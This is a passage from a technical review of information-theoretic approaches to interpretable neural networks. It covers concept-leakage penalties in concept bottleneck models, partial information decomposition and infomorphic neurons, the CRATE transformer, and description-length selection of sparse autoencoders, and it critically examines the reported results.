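Galliamov and colleagues penalise both parts, so the concept loss has to protect the first. Almudévar and colleagues leave the first part alone.

Another difference comes from adding up each unit's information separately instead of measuring it jointly. Suppose the "black wings" unit in the table leaks the length of the beak, which a clean "long beak" unit also encodes. Together, the two units carry 2 bits about the species, and they would still carry 2 bits if the first unit stopped leaking, because the second supplies the same information. Removing the leak would therefore lower a penalty on the first unit alone by 1 bit, but it would not change an exact, noise-free penalty on their joint information. The joint penalty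 thus does not discourage this leakage, which is the kind that OIS measures. With noise, a duplicate adds a little information, so the joint penalty can discourage it slightly.

### Lower leakage scores without stronger compression

Galliamov and colleagues tested their penalties on three datasets. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. AwA2 has 37,322 images of 50 animal species, with 45 concepts, and aPY has 32 classes of more varied things. These are the CUB results for the soft, jointly trained model, with OIS and NIS apparently multiplied by 100:

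| Measure | No penalty | Estimator-based penalty | Bound-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OIS | 4.69 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| NIS | 66.25 | 62.31 | 62.32 |
| OIS without the most informative half of the concepts | 16.29 | 13.23 | 13.26 |
| NIS without the most informative half of the concepts | 78.39 | 72.85 | 72.80 |
| Concept accuracy | 0.956 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Class accuracy | 0.708 | 0.726 | 0.727 |

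OIS fell by more than half. Chance level for NIS is 50, and its excess over chance fell by about a quarter, from 16.25 to 12.31. Class accuracy rose by nearly two percentage points. Training the plain model for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100 raised its class accuracy much more, to 0.795, but the estimator-based penalty still raised it further, to 0.810.

The improvement was less clear in other models. For the hard, independently trained model on CUB, OIS fell from 3.77 to 3.69 with the estimator-based penalty, a change far smaller than the variation between runs. For the hard joint model, class accuracy rose from 0.650 to 0.655 in the main results, but the appendix gives 0.647 for the same combination.

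On AwA2, several accuracies fell. The hard independent model dropped from 0.836 to 0.823 with the bound-based penalty. An autoregressive model, which predicts concepts one after another, dropped from 0.884 to 0.876 with that penalty and to 0.879 with the estimator-based one. Concept accuracy also fell slightly in many of the models. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the dataset is simple and leaves little room for improvement, which explains small gains better than it explains losses. Leakage scores on AwA2 were mostly lower with the penalty, but for two model families the published scores without the penalty are identical to those for CUB, including the standard deviations, so one set is presumably a copying error. On aPY, the soft joint model's accuracy improved from 0.797 to 0.860.

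In the intervention tests, the researchers replaced groups of predicted concepts with their true values in random order. They repeated this five times and averaged the accuracy over the number of corrected groups. With the estimator-based penalty, the soft joint model's average rose from 54.4% to 64.6% on CUB and from 84.8% to 92.2% on AwA2. Galliamov and colleagues say that accuracy rose steadily with each correction in the penalised models but dipped midway in the plain soft joint model. However, accuracy that rose steadily from the 72.6% in the main CUB results could not average 64.6%. The two experiments must therefore have differed in some way, and the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute figures.

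They also replaced some of the CUB concepts with random ones:

| Random concepts | No penalty | Estimator-based penalty | Bound-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4% | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| 4 | 53.1% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| 32 | 46.1% | 51.2% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 32.1% | 29.3% | 30.5% |

With 64 random concepts, both penalised models did worse than the plain one. Galliamov and colleagues see this sensitivity to the concept list as an advantage, since it could help people recognise a bad list. One would also expect this result if the penalised models relied more on the named concepts and less on leaked information.

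If limiting input information removes leakage, as proposed, a larger $\beta$ should have a visible effect. Galliamov and colleagues tried six values of $\beta$ between 0.10 and 0.90 on the soft joint model and called the results inconclusive. On CUB, class accuracy with the estimator-based penalty stayed between 0.724 and 0.729. They reported only accuracies for the sweep, so it does not show whether leakage changed with $\beta$.

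Their measurements of input information are harder to reconcile with the mechanism. The penalties reduced $I(X;\hat C)$ as intended in IntCEM, which represents each concept with several numbers, but in the soft joint model $I(X;\hat C)$ was higher with the penalties than without them. That model's leakage score (OIS) still fell by more than half, so a reduction in $I(X;\hat C)$ cannot explain the drop.

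Galliamov and colleagues argue that the plain model compresses too much and discards useful features, while the penalised model keeps what is relevant to the label. The units' total information about the input can rise while leakage falls, if they gain more information about their own concepts than they lose about everything else. However, concept accuracy barely changed. The penalised units carried more information about the label, and some of that could be leakage that OIS and NIS do not detect. The measurement is also uncertain. If the plain model has no noise of its own, any finite estimate of $I(X;\hat C)$ depends on assumptions about noise.

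Noise is another possible explanation, because it blurs the small differences in score through which information can leak. Both penalised versions have noisy concept units, which the plain soft joint model lacks, and they gave almost the same results although only one contains an explicit information term. The experiment needs a control with the same noisy units and $\beta = 0$, but the smallest $\beta$ in the sweep was 0.10.

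A theorem in the paper gives the penalised model a better guarantee on new data if $\beta$ is small enough, but it does not cover the experiments. With the 4,796 training images of CUB, the derivation requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.002, and the experiments used a value more than 200 times larger.

### Removing information about withheld attributes

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage more directly. They gave the model some of each dataset's known attributes, called concepts, as labels during training and withheld others. For Shapes3D, the task was to name the object's shape, and the withheld attributes were the colours of the floor and wall, which helped to determine the answer. For CUB, the concepts came from 12 randomly chosen groups of attributes, and another 15 groups were withheld.

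They then trained two classifiers to predict a withheld attribute, one from the true concepts and the other from the concepts plus the network's units. The score is how much adding the units reduces uncertainty about the attribute, as a share of the attribute's entropy. A score of 0% means the units add no information about the attribute beyond what the concepts provide.

The table gives the results for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, followed by their model with a low, medium and high $\gamma$:

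| Dataset | Information about withheld, task-relevant attributes | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% → 10.7% → 6.7% → 0.0% | 99.9% → 92.7% → 46.0% → 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% → 2.5% → 0.2% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 100.0% → 32.2% → 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% → 18.0% → 18.1% → 17.6% | 73.8% → 72.4% → 70.8% → 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% → 3.4% → 2.8% → 2.4% | 77.6% → 78.3% → 77.4% → 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% → 1.0% → 0.9% → 0.7% | 91.1% → 90.6% → 90.1% → 88.7% |

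On the two synthetic datasets, MPI3D and Shapes3D, the penalty could remove all measurable information about these attributes. Accuracy then collapsed, because the concepts alone do not determine the answer. The penalty had a much weaker effect on the photographs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3.3 points while the leakage score fell by less than one point. The reduction on CUB was about as large as the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the information is difficult on datasets with a lot of variation, and suggest that it depends on the network's capacity.

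MPI3D and Shapes3D also had a withheld attribute that was irrelevant to the task. The ordinary concept model retained 7.4% of the information about it on MPI3D and 20.6% on Shapes3D. Even the lowest $\gamma$ reduced both to zero. This is the most favourable result for the method, since removing irrelevant information need not lower accuracy. Even at the highest $\gamma$, concept accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB and from 98.1% to 97.6% on AwA2, and it did not change on CIFAR-10.

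The leakage score tests each withheld attribute separately, so it can miss information about a combination of them. The Shapes3D result at low $\gamma$ shows this weakness. Only 2.5% of the information about the withheld colours remained, but the model named every shape correctly. A model that rounded its concepts to yes or no before predicting named only 29.7% correctly. The units with low $\gamma$ must therefore still have contained nearly all the information about shape that was missing from the concepts.

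Almudévar and colleagues also reported that a higher $\gamma$ made the units more similar to the concept labels, more disentangled and less impure according to OIS. The gain in similarity is close to what the penalty trains for, since the penalty pulls each unit towards a value set by its label. Across models, OIS correlated with the amount of information about withheld attributes, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90 on the five datasets. OIS is therefore a more useful warning than its definition suggests, although it does not replace a direct test. The correlation with disentanglement was weaker and not significant on Shapes3D or CIFAR-10.

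In their intervention tests, they first corrected the concepts that the model was least confident about. The ordinary concept model sometimes made more errors after several corrections. Their own model with low or medium $\gamma$ generally did best when they corrected only some of the concepts, and a higher $\gamma$ helped more when they corrected many. On AwA2, where little information had leaked in the first place, the methods performed almost equally. Correcting concepts in random order led to the same conclusions, with more variation. Neither these experiments nor those of Galliamov and colleagues tested whether people understood the units better.

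### Whether a model needs some leakage

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of task accuracy should not count against their method, because it shows that predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, disagrees with the aim of removing all leakage. A list of concepts is complete for a task if

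$$I(Y;X\mid C) \approx 0$$

which means that the image adds almost nothing about the label once the concepts are known. He argues that real lists are rarely complete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will need. A model for recognising reptiles cannot do well if "scales" is missing from its list and it may use only the listed concepts. In his experiment on CUB, reducing the number of concepts did more harm to models that restrict leakage about the label.

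This helps explain why accuracy could rise in one set of experiments and fall in the other. Galliamov and colleagues used all 112 of their CUB concepts, so the penalised model needed less information from outside the list, whereas Almudévar and colleagues deliberately withheld attributes that mattered.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that evidence of leakage making models less interpretable is often inconclusive, partly because researchers don't agree on a measurable definition of interpretability. He proposes keeping "benign" leakage, which improves accuracy without preventing interventions from working. To obtain it, he also trains the model to minimise the task loss when all the concepts have their true values. But a unit that responds well to corrections isn't necessarily readable. The "black wings" unit in the example could respond perfectly to a correction and still encode the species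 in its exact score, which someone who reads only its name would not expect.

Almudévar and colleagues suggest a compromise for future work: the model would have one extra, unnamed part for task-relevant information that the concepts miss, while the penalty would keep such information out of the named units. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts such side channels as leakage. However, where the information leaks matters to someone reading individual units, because an unnamed part is not labelled as a concept such as black wings.

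## Giving every neuron its own information goal

The methods so far add an information term to a loss that the whole network shares. *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2025) replaces the shared loss with a separate goal for each neuron, built entirely from information quantities. Training adjusts each neuron's weights using only that neuron's inputs and output. The goal depends on whether two inputs supply the same information, which mutual information cannot determine.

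### What mutual information leaves out

Suppose a neuron's output $Y$ depends on two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Mutual information gives three numbers: the bits that each source supplies about $Y$ alone, and the bits that they supply together. Here are four cases built from independent fair bits:

| What the output contains | From $X_1$ | From $X_2$ | From both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of one bit that both sources contain | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
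| The exclusive-or (xor) of one bit from each source | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two bits, one from each source | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| One bit that both sources contain, and the xor of another bit from each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Either source is enough to know the output in the copy case, while neither helps without the other in the xor case. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases to letters. Two letters with the same message are redundant, but an encrypted letter and another with the key are useful only together.

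The last two cases have identical numbers, although the sources share one bit in one case and nothing in the other. This is because mutual information measures how many bits each source supplies, but not which bits they are.

Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, splits the information into four parts: $U_1$ and $U_2$, which only one source supplies (unique), $R$, which either source supplies (redundant), and $S$, which only the combination supplies (synergistic). They must satisfy

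$$I(Y;X_1) = U_1 + R, \qquad I(Y;X_2) = U_2 + R$$

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S$$

Adding the noise that neither source explains gives the neuron's whole output entropy:

$$H(Y) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S + H(Y\mid X_1,X_2)$$

The four unknown parts are constrained by only three equations, so no weighted sum of the mutual informations isolates a single part. The nearest classical quantity is the co-information, $I(Y;X_1)+I(Y;X_2)-I(Y;X_1,X_2)$, which equals $R-S$. It is zero in both of the last two cases because redundancy and synergy are equal in each (both are zero in one case and 1 bit in the other).

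### Rival measures of redundancy

A definition of redundancy supplies the missing equation, but Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which to use. Critics objected to Williams and Beer's own measure because it assigns 1 bit of redundancy to the third case, in which the sources are independent and each supplies a different bit. They argued that the measure compares the amount of information in the sources and ignores whether the content is the same.

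Better definitions have not settled the matter, because some reasonable requirements conflict. Three such requirements are that independent sources have no redundancy in the third case, that no part is ever negative, and that renaming the output's values changes nothing. Liardi and colleagues list a theorem that no measure can satisfy all three when there are three or more sources, given two basic rules that almost every measure follows. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) adds to the known conflicts.

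Makkeh and colleagues use a measure called shared exclusions, mainly because it is differentiable, so training can follow its gradient. It asks how the probability of the actual output changes on learning that $X_1$ has its actual value *or* $X_2$ has its actual value, without learning which:

$$R = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y\mid x_1 \text{ or } x_2)}{p(y)}\right]$$

Take the xor case when both bits are 0, so that the output is 0. Learning that at least one bit is 0 leaves three equally likely pairs, and only one of them gives the output 0. The probability of the true output falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the redundancy is $\log_2(2/3) = -0.58$ bits. Some researchers interpret negative parts as misinformation. Applying both measures to the first three cases gives:

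| Case | Measure | Redundant | Unique to each source | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Either | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Xor | Williams and Beer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Xor | Shared exclusions | −0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| One bit from each source | Williams and Beer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One bit from each source | Shared exclusions | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The measures give the same result for copying but different results for the other cases. The shared-exclusions measure counts less than half of the xor bit as synergy, even though neither source alone supplies any of it. A goal such as "avoid synergy" therefore has no exact meaning without a specified measure.

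### The infomorphic neuron

In *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (2015), Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues proposed building neural goals from these parts, before a suitable differentiable measure existed. Makkeh and colleagues implemented the idea and called the result an infomorphic neuron.

The neuron has two kinds of input, modelled on the separate branches of pyramidal neurons in the brain's cortex. Receptive inputs carry the data, and contextual inputs guide learning. The neuron forms one weighted sum of each kind, $r$ and $c$. Its output is 1 with probability $\sigma(A(r,c))$ and −1 otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Two of the three experiments used

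$$A(r,c) = r\,\big(0.5 + \sigma(2rc)\big)$$

Context can strengthen or weaken the response but never reverse its direction. With $r = 1$, for example, the probability of an output of 1 is 0.73 if the context is 0, 0.81 if it is 2 and 0.63 if it is −2.

The goal is a weighted sum of the five parts of the output entropy:

$$G = \Gamma_r U_r + \Gamma_c U_c + \Gamma_{\text{red}} R + \Gamma_{\text{syn}} S + \Gamma_{\text{noise}} H(Y\mid r,c)$$

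Increasing a part raises $G$ if its weight is positive and lowers $G$ if its weight is negative. For each batch, the method sorts $r$ and $c$ into bins, counts how often each combination occurs, and computes the five parts. It then changes the neuron's weights in the direction that raises $G$. It computes the gradient with the counts held fixed, including only the effect of the neuron's weights on the firing probabilities.

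Supervised learning fits this scheme if the receptive input is an image and the contextual input is its label. Consider a neuron whose label input indicates whether the image is a 3. If the neuron responds to stroke thickness, it carries information that only the image supplies. If it copies the label, it carries information that only the context supplies, and it will fail on new, unlabelled images. If it responds exactly when the image shows a 3, it carries information that both inputs supply, so rewarding redundancy favours this behaviour. With ten equally common digits, the reward can reach 0.47 bits, the entropy of "3 or not 3".

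### Digits, bars and memories

Makkeh and colleagues trained ten such neurons on MNIST, one for each digit. They gave redundancy a weight of 1, and the unique and synergistic parts weights of 0.1 to keep neurons from settling on a constant output. To test the network, they set the label input to 0 and predicted the digit whose neuron had the highest firing probability. Accuracy averaged 89.7% over 100 runs, compared with 91.9% for logistic regression. Without a label, $A(r,0)=r$, so each neuron computes what logistic regression computes. The two methods differ only in how they find the weights.

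The second experiment used unlabelled images of up to eight horizontal bars, each present half the time independently of the others. Each of eight neurons received the whole image as receptive input and the other seven neurons' outputs as context. Each neuron was trained to maximise $U_r$, the information that the image supplies and the other neurons do not. In 298 of 300 runs, each neuron came to represent a different bar. In the other two runs, two neurons represented the same bar and no neuron represented one of the bars.

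The neuron's structure prevents the problem of independent codes, in which a unit for "A and B differ" can replace a unit for A. The sign of one weighted sum of pixels determines which output is more likely, context cannot reverse this, and no single weighted sum can compute xor. The goal alone would not rule out a unit for "A and B differ", because if $r$ could signal this, its output would be as unpredictable from a neuron for B as the output of a unit for A, and $U_r$ would be the same. Makkeh and colleagues also needed a training schedule that kept the neurons noisy at first, so that they could compete for bars before settling on one.

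The third experiment used a memory similar to a Hopfield network, in which interconnected neurons can restore a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Each of 100 neurons received one element of a pattern as receptive input and the outputs of the other 99 neurons as context. The goal again emphasised redundancy, since the other neurons should learn to supply the same information as the pattern. The network stored 35 patterns with more than 95% retrieval accuracy, compared with 14 patterns for a classical Hopfield network.

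Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, extended this experiment with a simpler activation function and a binning method that lets gradients through. Their capacities are in patterns per neuron:

| What each neuron maximises | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Classical Hebbian rule (no information goal) | 0.14 |
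| Redundancy between the pattern element and the other neurons' input | 1.59 |
| Mutual information between the output and the pattern element | 1.62 |
| Mutual information between the output and both inputs | 0.85 |
| Co-information | no patterns stored |
| Best goal from a search over the weights | 1.70 |

A network of 100 neurons trained to maximise redundancy could therefore hold about 159 patterns, but these tests started the network in the correct pattern. When Blümel and colleagues corrupted the starting state, none of the methods they compared could correct much damage once the network held more than about 0.8 patterns per neuron.

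Ordinary mutual information with the pattern element worked as well as redundancy, so training on this task did not need the decomposition. Blümel and colleagues respond that the mutual information goal works because it implicitly maximises redundancy. Below capacity, nearly all of the mutual information is redundant. Above capacity, retrieval fails but mutual information stays high, because information that only the pattern element supplies replaces the redundant part. The decomposition therefore helps to diagnose the failure.

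### A third input for hidden layers

The digit network had no hidden layer, and each neuron's label input specified which digit to detect. Hidden neurons aren't assigned a digit, so if each one maximises the redundancy between the image and the whole label, many will learn the same thing. Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024), in *What Should a Neuron Aim For?*, therefore added a lateral input that carries the outputs of other neurons in the same layer.

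With three inputs, the decomposition has 18 parts. Some combine redundancy and synergy, such as information that is available from the image alone and also from the label and the other neurons, but only when those two are combined. The goal has one weight for each part and one for the noise term, 19 in total.

Schneider and colleagues chose these weights in two ways. In the first, they reasoned that a useful hidden neuron should carry information that the image and the label share but that the other neurons do not already supply. This information is a single part of the decomposition, so they gave it a weight of 1 and every other part a weight of 0. In the second, they ran six automated searches of 1,000 trials each for the weights that gave the highest validation accuracy. With 100 hidden neurons, the goal chosen by reasoning reached 92.8% accuracy on MNIST, and the goal found by search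 reached 94.9%.

They then set the searched weights to zero one at a time and found that four were critical. The search allowed values from −1 to 1.

| Information in the neuron's output | Searched weight |
|---|---|
| Shared by the image and the label, but absent from other neurons | 0.98 |
| Shared by the image and other neurons, but absent from the label | −0.99 |
| Shared by all three | 0.33 |
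| Available from the image combined with the label, or with other neurons, but from no input alone | −0.97 |

The search thus kept the reasoned goal almost unchanged and added to it. The second weight penalises neurons for repeating irrelevant information. The third moderately rewards them for repeating relevant information, which the reasoned goal did not include. The activation function mattered less, since a simple sum of the three inputs gave between 94.9% and 95.1%.

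### Accuracy, layer size and depth

Schneider and colleagues also trained a network with the same connections by backpropagation, the standard method, which calculates how each weight affects one shared loss. The infomorphic network was as accurate as this one with up to 100 hidden neurons. Its accuracy peaked at 500 neurons and then declined, apparently because so many interacting neurons did not settle.

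Limiting each neuron to at most 100 lateral connections solved this problem. Accuracy then kept rising with layer size and reached 97.5% with 2,000 neurons, compared with 98.0% for backpropagation. Another version, in which the hidden neurons received feedback from the output layer instead of the label, did worse with 100 neurons but worked well in large layers.

Preliminary tests with more hidden layers used the same goal weights. A network with hidden layers of 800 and 200 neurons reached 97.2%, and one with layers of 600, 200 and 200 reached 97.1%, both about the same as a single layer of 1,000. A network with layers of 1,600 and 400 reached 97.7%, slightly more than a single layer of 2,000. However, the deeper network's neurons received feedback from the output layer as well as the label, so the gain may not come from depth.

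MNIST is an easy test. On CIFAR-10, with 100 hidden neurons, a goal found by a new search reached 42.5% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for backpropagation and 41.1% for the goal found on MNIST. All three are well below the nearly 80% that Cogswell and colleagues' networks reached on CIFAR-10 in 2015. The experiment shows that the local goals can match backpropagation in a small, fully connected network, but gives little indication of how they would perform in a stronger one.

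The method also relies on rough estimates. It sorts each of the three inputs into 20 bins, which gives 8,000 combinations, but uses batches of only 1,024 examples, so at least 87% of the combinations are empty in any batch. Counts this sparse tend to overstate information. Larger batches did not change the accuracy, so the estimates appear good enough for training, but the reported bits may still be inaccurate.

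### A readable goal and a readable feature

Makkeh and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues both describe their neurons as interpretable. This can mean that a person can understand the goal a neuron was trained to meet, or that a person can name the feature it learned to respond to. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their form of interpretability shows what kind of information processing a class of problems requires, whereas other approaches try to explain how a network solves a specific task.

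The experiments mainly support the claim about readable goals. Someone who knows the five parts can roughly predict from a neuron's goal what the neuron will do, and Makkeh and colleagues moved between three different kinds of learning by changing the weights, the inputs and the activation function. The parts also help locate faults. In the two failed runs with the bars, the neurons that shared a bar had unusually high redundancy and low unique information. On MNIST, neurons for easily confused digits carried more information that the image supplied but the label did not.

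Goals found by search are harder to interpret, because different goals can work equally well. Blümel and colleagues describe two that give their memory network capacities of 1.68 and 1.70, with overlapping margins of error. One discourages information that only the pattern element supplies, with a weight of −0.27. The other gives that information a weight of 0.48, more than the 0.25 it gives to redundancy. Weights found by search are therefore one way to solve the task and may not show what it requires.

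The evidence for readable features comes from very simple networks. On MNIST, pictures of the neurons' weights resemble the digits, but Makkeh and colleagues had assigned a digit to each neuron in advance, and the weights from logistic regression look much the same. The bars experiment is stronger evidence because nobody assigned bars to the neurons. However, its images contained only eight independent bars, and the neurons could not compute the alternative features that can make independent codes hard to read.

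Hidden neurons would be a better test, but Schneider and colleagues did not examine what theirs represented. Their goal does not directly constrain the form of the feature, whereas the filter loss rewards a single peak of activity for one category. It may even favour features that are hard to describe. If the image and the label each determine a hidden neuron's output exactly, the redundancy between them equals the output's entropy. A neuron that responds to an arbitrary five digits then scores higher than one that responds to a single digit, as it would with a reward for information about the class. The lateral input discourages neurons from duplicating one another, but different neurons can still respond to different arbitrary groups of digits. A person could therefore understand every neuron's goal and still be unable to name what most of the neurons respond to.

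## Compression objectives in language models and the cost of readable units

Most of the neurons discussed in the previous section belonged to small networks that classified digits. Researchers have also applied compression objectives to language models, which have tens of thousands of neurons or more, and nobody has a complete list of what those neurons should represent.

### The coding rate in CRATE

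The coding rate estimates how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors to a chosen precision. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (Yu, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) introduces CRATE, a variant of the transformer designed around the coding rate. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, split their input into tokens, which are roughly words in text and patches in images. Each layer first exchanges information between tokens in an attention block and then processes each token separately in a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP's hidden units are the neurons that interpretability researchers usually study.

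If the matrix $Z$ has a column of $d$ numbers for each of $N$ tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is the precision, the coding rate is

$$R(Z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\det\left(I + \frac{d}{N\varepsilon^2}\,ZZ^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

The formula treats the tokens as draws from a Gaussian with mean zero. If $d = 2$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with a variance of 1 each, the rate is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(3 \times 3) = 1.58$ bits. If the total variance of 2 lies along one direction instead, the rate falls to $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 5 = 1.16$ bits, so tokens that occupy fewer directions take fewer bits to store.

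Yu and colleagues want tokens to be diverse overall but compact within each of $K$ low-dimensional subspaces, which the network learns. Their objective, sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

$$R(Z) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(U_k^{\mathsf T} Z) - \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0$$

where $U_k$ projects the tokens onto subspace $k$ and $\lVert Z\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. The first term stops all the tokens from collapsing to one point, and the second rewards compactness within the subspaces. Neither term favours readable axes, because rotating the tokens and the subspaces together leaves both unchanged, just as rotation leaves a covariance penalty unchanged. Yu and colleagues point out this invariance and add the sparsity term to align the representation with individual coordinates.

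CRATE builds this objective into the structure of its layers. Each layer's attention block approximates one gradient step that lowers the second term. The block that replaces the MLP then takes one step of a sparse-coding algorithm, which subtracts a threshold and sets negative values to zero. Training uses the ordinary classification loss, with no explicit compression penalty, to learn the subspaces and the sparse-coding directions.

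Yu and colleagues checked whether trained layers behave as intended. On ImageNet photographs, the second term and the share of nonzero entries generally fell from one layer to the next, and trained layers reduced them much more effectively than untrained ones. CRATE was slightly less accurate than a standard vision transformer of similar size. With 22.8 million parameters, it classified 70.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 72.4% for a standard transformer with 22.1 million. Enlarging CRATE to 77.6 million parameters raised its accuracy only to 71.3%, while a standard transformer with 5.7 million reached 71.5%.

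Yu and colleagues call the architecture "fully mathematically interpretable". As with infomorphic neurons, this description refers to the purpose of the computation. A person can know that a block makes its output sparse without knowing what any unit responds to.

### CRATE as a language model

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, tested individual units. They adapted CRATE to predict the next token and widened its sparse-coding block to match the number of hidden units in GPT-2. They trained both architectures from scratch on the Pile, a large text dataset, in versions with 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 layers. The smallest models had about 6.5 million parameters. At 12 layers, CRATE had 81 million and GPT-2 had 124 million, because CRATE uses the same matrices for several operations.

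Bai and Ma measured readability with automated explanation scores. One language model (Mistral-7B) wrote the explanations, another (LLaMA-2-7B) predicted the activations, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The test excerpts came in three sets: a mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts, random excerpts only, and excerpts of just eight tokens that covered the whole range of activation. These are the average correlations, multiplied by 100:

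| Layers | Strongest and random, GPT-2 → CRATE | Random only, GPT-2 → CRATE | Short excerpts, GPT-2 → CRATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 → 3.9 | 8.9 → 4.8 | 14.2 → 10.1 |
| 2 | 4.2 → 8.1 | 2.0 → 7.0 | 10.2 → 11.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 → 9.1 | 1.4 → 8.4 | 9.2 → 11.2 |
| 6 | 5.4 → 8.0 | 3.1 → 6.4 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| 12 | 6.3 → 6.8 | 2.7 → 5.1 | 8.7 → 8.9 |

CRATE scored higher than GPT-2 on all three measures at every depth except one layer, where GPT-2 scored higher on all three. The improvement of "up to 103%" in the abstract is the gain on random excerpts with six layers. The relative gains with two and three layers were larger, but only because GPT-2's scores there were close to zero. All the scores are low. CRATE's correlation in the 103% case was 0.064, which means that the explanations accounted for less than half a percent of the variance in activation. With 12 layers, CRATE's advantage nearly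 disappeared on two of the three measures.

The gap also depended on the model that predicted the activations. When Bai and Ma repeated the first test with a larger predictor, LLaMA-2-70B, CRATE's lead shrank from 3.4 points to about 0.2 for the two-layer networks and from 4.6 to 1.6 for the three-layer networks. They conclude that the choice of predictor doesn't affect the main comparison, but a lead that mostly disappears with a better predictor is weak evidence of a difference between the neurons.

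Sparsity complicates the comparison further. CRATE is designed to produce sparse activations, but the activations Bai and Ma scored were denser than GPT-2's. They explain that CRATE's activations form the layer's whole representation, whereas GPT-2 adds its MLP output to a dense signal that bypasses the block. A sparse neuron may not fire in any of five random excerpts, which makes its behaviour hard to score. Bai and Ma acknowledge that small random samples can miss a neuron's behaviour, so the test with the largest relative gains may partly favour denser neurons.

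They concede that CRATE predicts text less well. The next-token losses for the three smallest sizes were:

| Layers | GPT-2 | CRATE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 3.55 |
| 3 | 3.11 | 3.46 |

If the losses are in nats, as is usual, the three-layer CRATE gave the correct token about 30% less probability than GPT-2 did, on geometric average. These models were nearly the same size as their GPT-2 counterparts, so CRATE's smaller parameter count cannot explain much of the difference. Bai and Ma suggest that the sparse-coding block is responsible.

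Poor performance and small size are unlikely explanations for CRATE's scores. A worse model might have simpler neurons merely because it has learned less, but Bai and Ma found that a CRATE checkpoint from late in training scored higher than an earlier one with a worse loss. The 12-layer CRATE also scored higher than the six-layer GPT-2, which has about the same number of parameters. These comparisons don't isolate the sparse rate reduction objective, though, because CRATE also differs from GPT-2 in its shared matrices and in where information bypasses a block. A network with those changes but no sparsity threshold would be a better control.

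Bai and Ma also trained sparse autoencoders on both architectures. On the short excerpts, the autoencoder raised the score by 38.1 points for GPT-2 and 34.8 for CRATE, whereas the choice of architecture had changed it by at most about four points in either direction. On the mixture of strongest and random excerpts, the autoencoder raised GPT-2's score by 6.5 points but lowered CRATE's by 10.2. Building sparsity into the model was therefore not a substitute for applying an autoencoder afterwards, at least for explaining neurons on short excerpts.

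### Choosing a sparse autoencoder by description length

A sparse autoencoder can have readable or unreadable units, depending on how it is trained. Its decoder reconstructs the original activations by adding one direction for each active unit. The usual loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty or limit on the number of active units.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that the number of active units is only part of the cost of an explanation. Someone who sends the explanation to another person also has to specify which units are active. If $L_0$ units are active out of $D$, and each activation takes $B$ bits, the description length is at most about

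$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

They apply this to an existing sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 units, of which 65 are active on a typical token. At 7 bits per activation, each active unit takes $7 + \log_2 25{,}000 = 21.6$ bits, or 1,405 bits for all 65. Sending GPT-2's 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder because it recovers only 93% of the variance.

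Doubling the dictionary from 25,000 to 50,000 units adds one bit to the description of each active unit, so the total description gets shorter only if the average number of active units falls from 65 to 62 or fewer. A sparsity penalty does not count the extra bits, so it would allow an enormous dictionary with one unit for every possible text. For sequences of 128 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, the formula gives a description length of about 2,006 bits with such a dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two parts of the description length instead of adding them. Both figures exceed the 1,405 bits needed with the 25,000-unit dictionary and 65 active units.

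Ayonrinde and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by training autoencoders of different widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error. Narrow autoencoders with many active units learned small fragments or diffuse patterns, and very wide ones with few active units learned something close to whole digits. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned strokes that several digits share. This result is intuitive, but they judged it by looking at samples of the units and did not run a study with other people. They used description length only to choose among trained autoencoders, and suggest adding it to the loss as an information penalty in future work.

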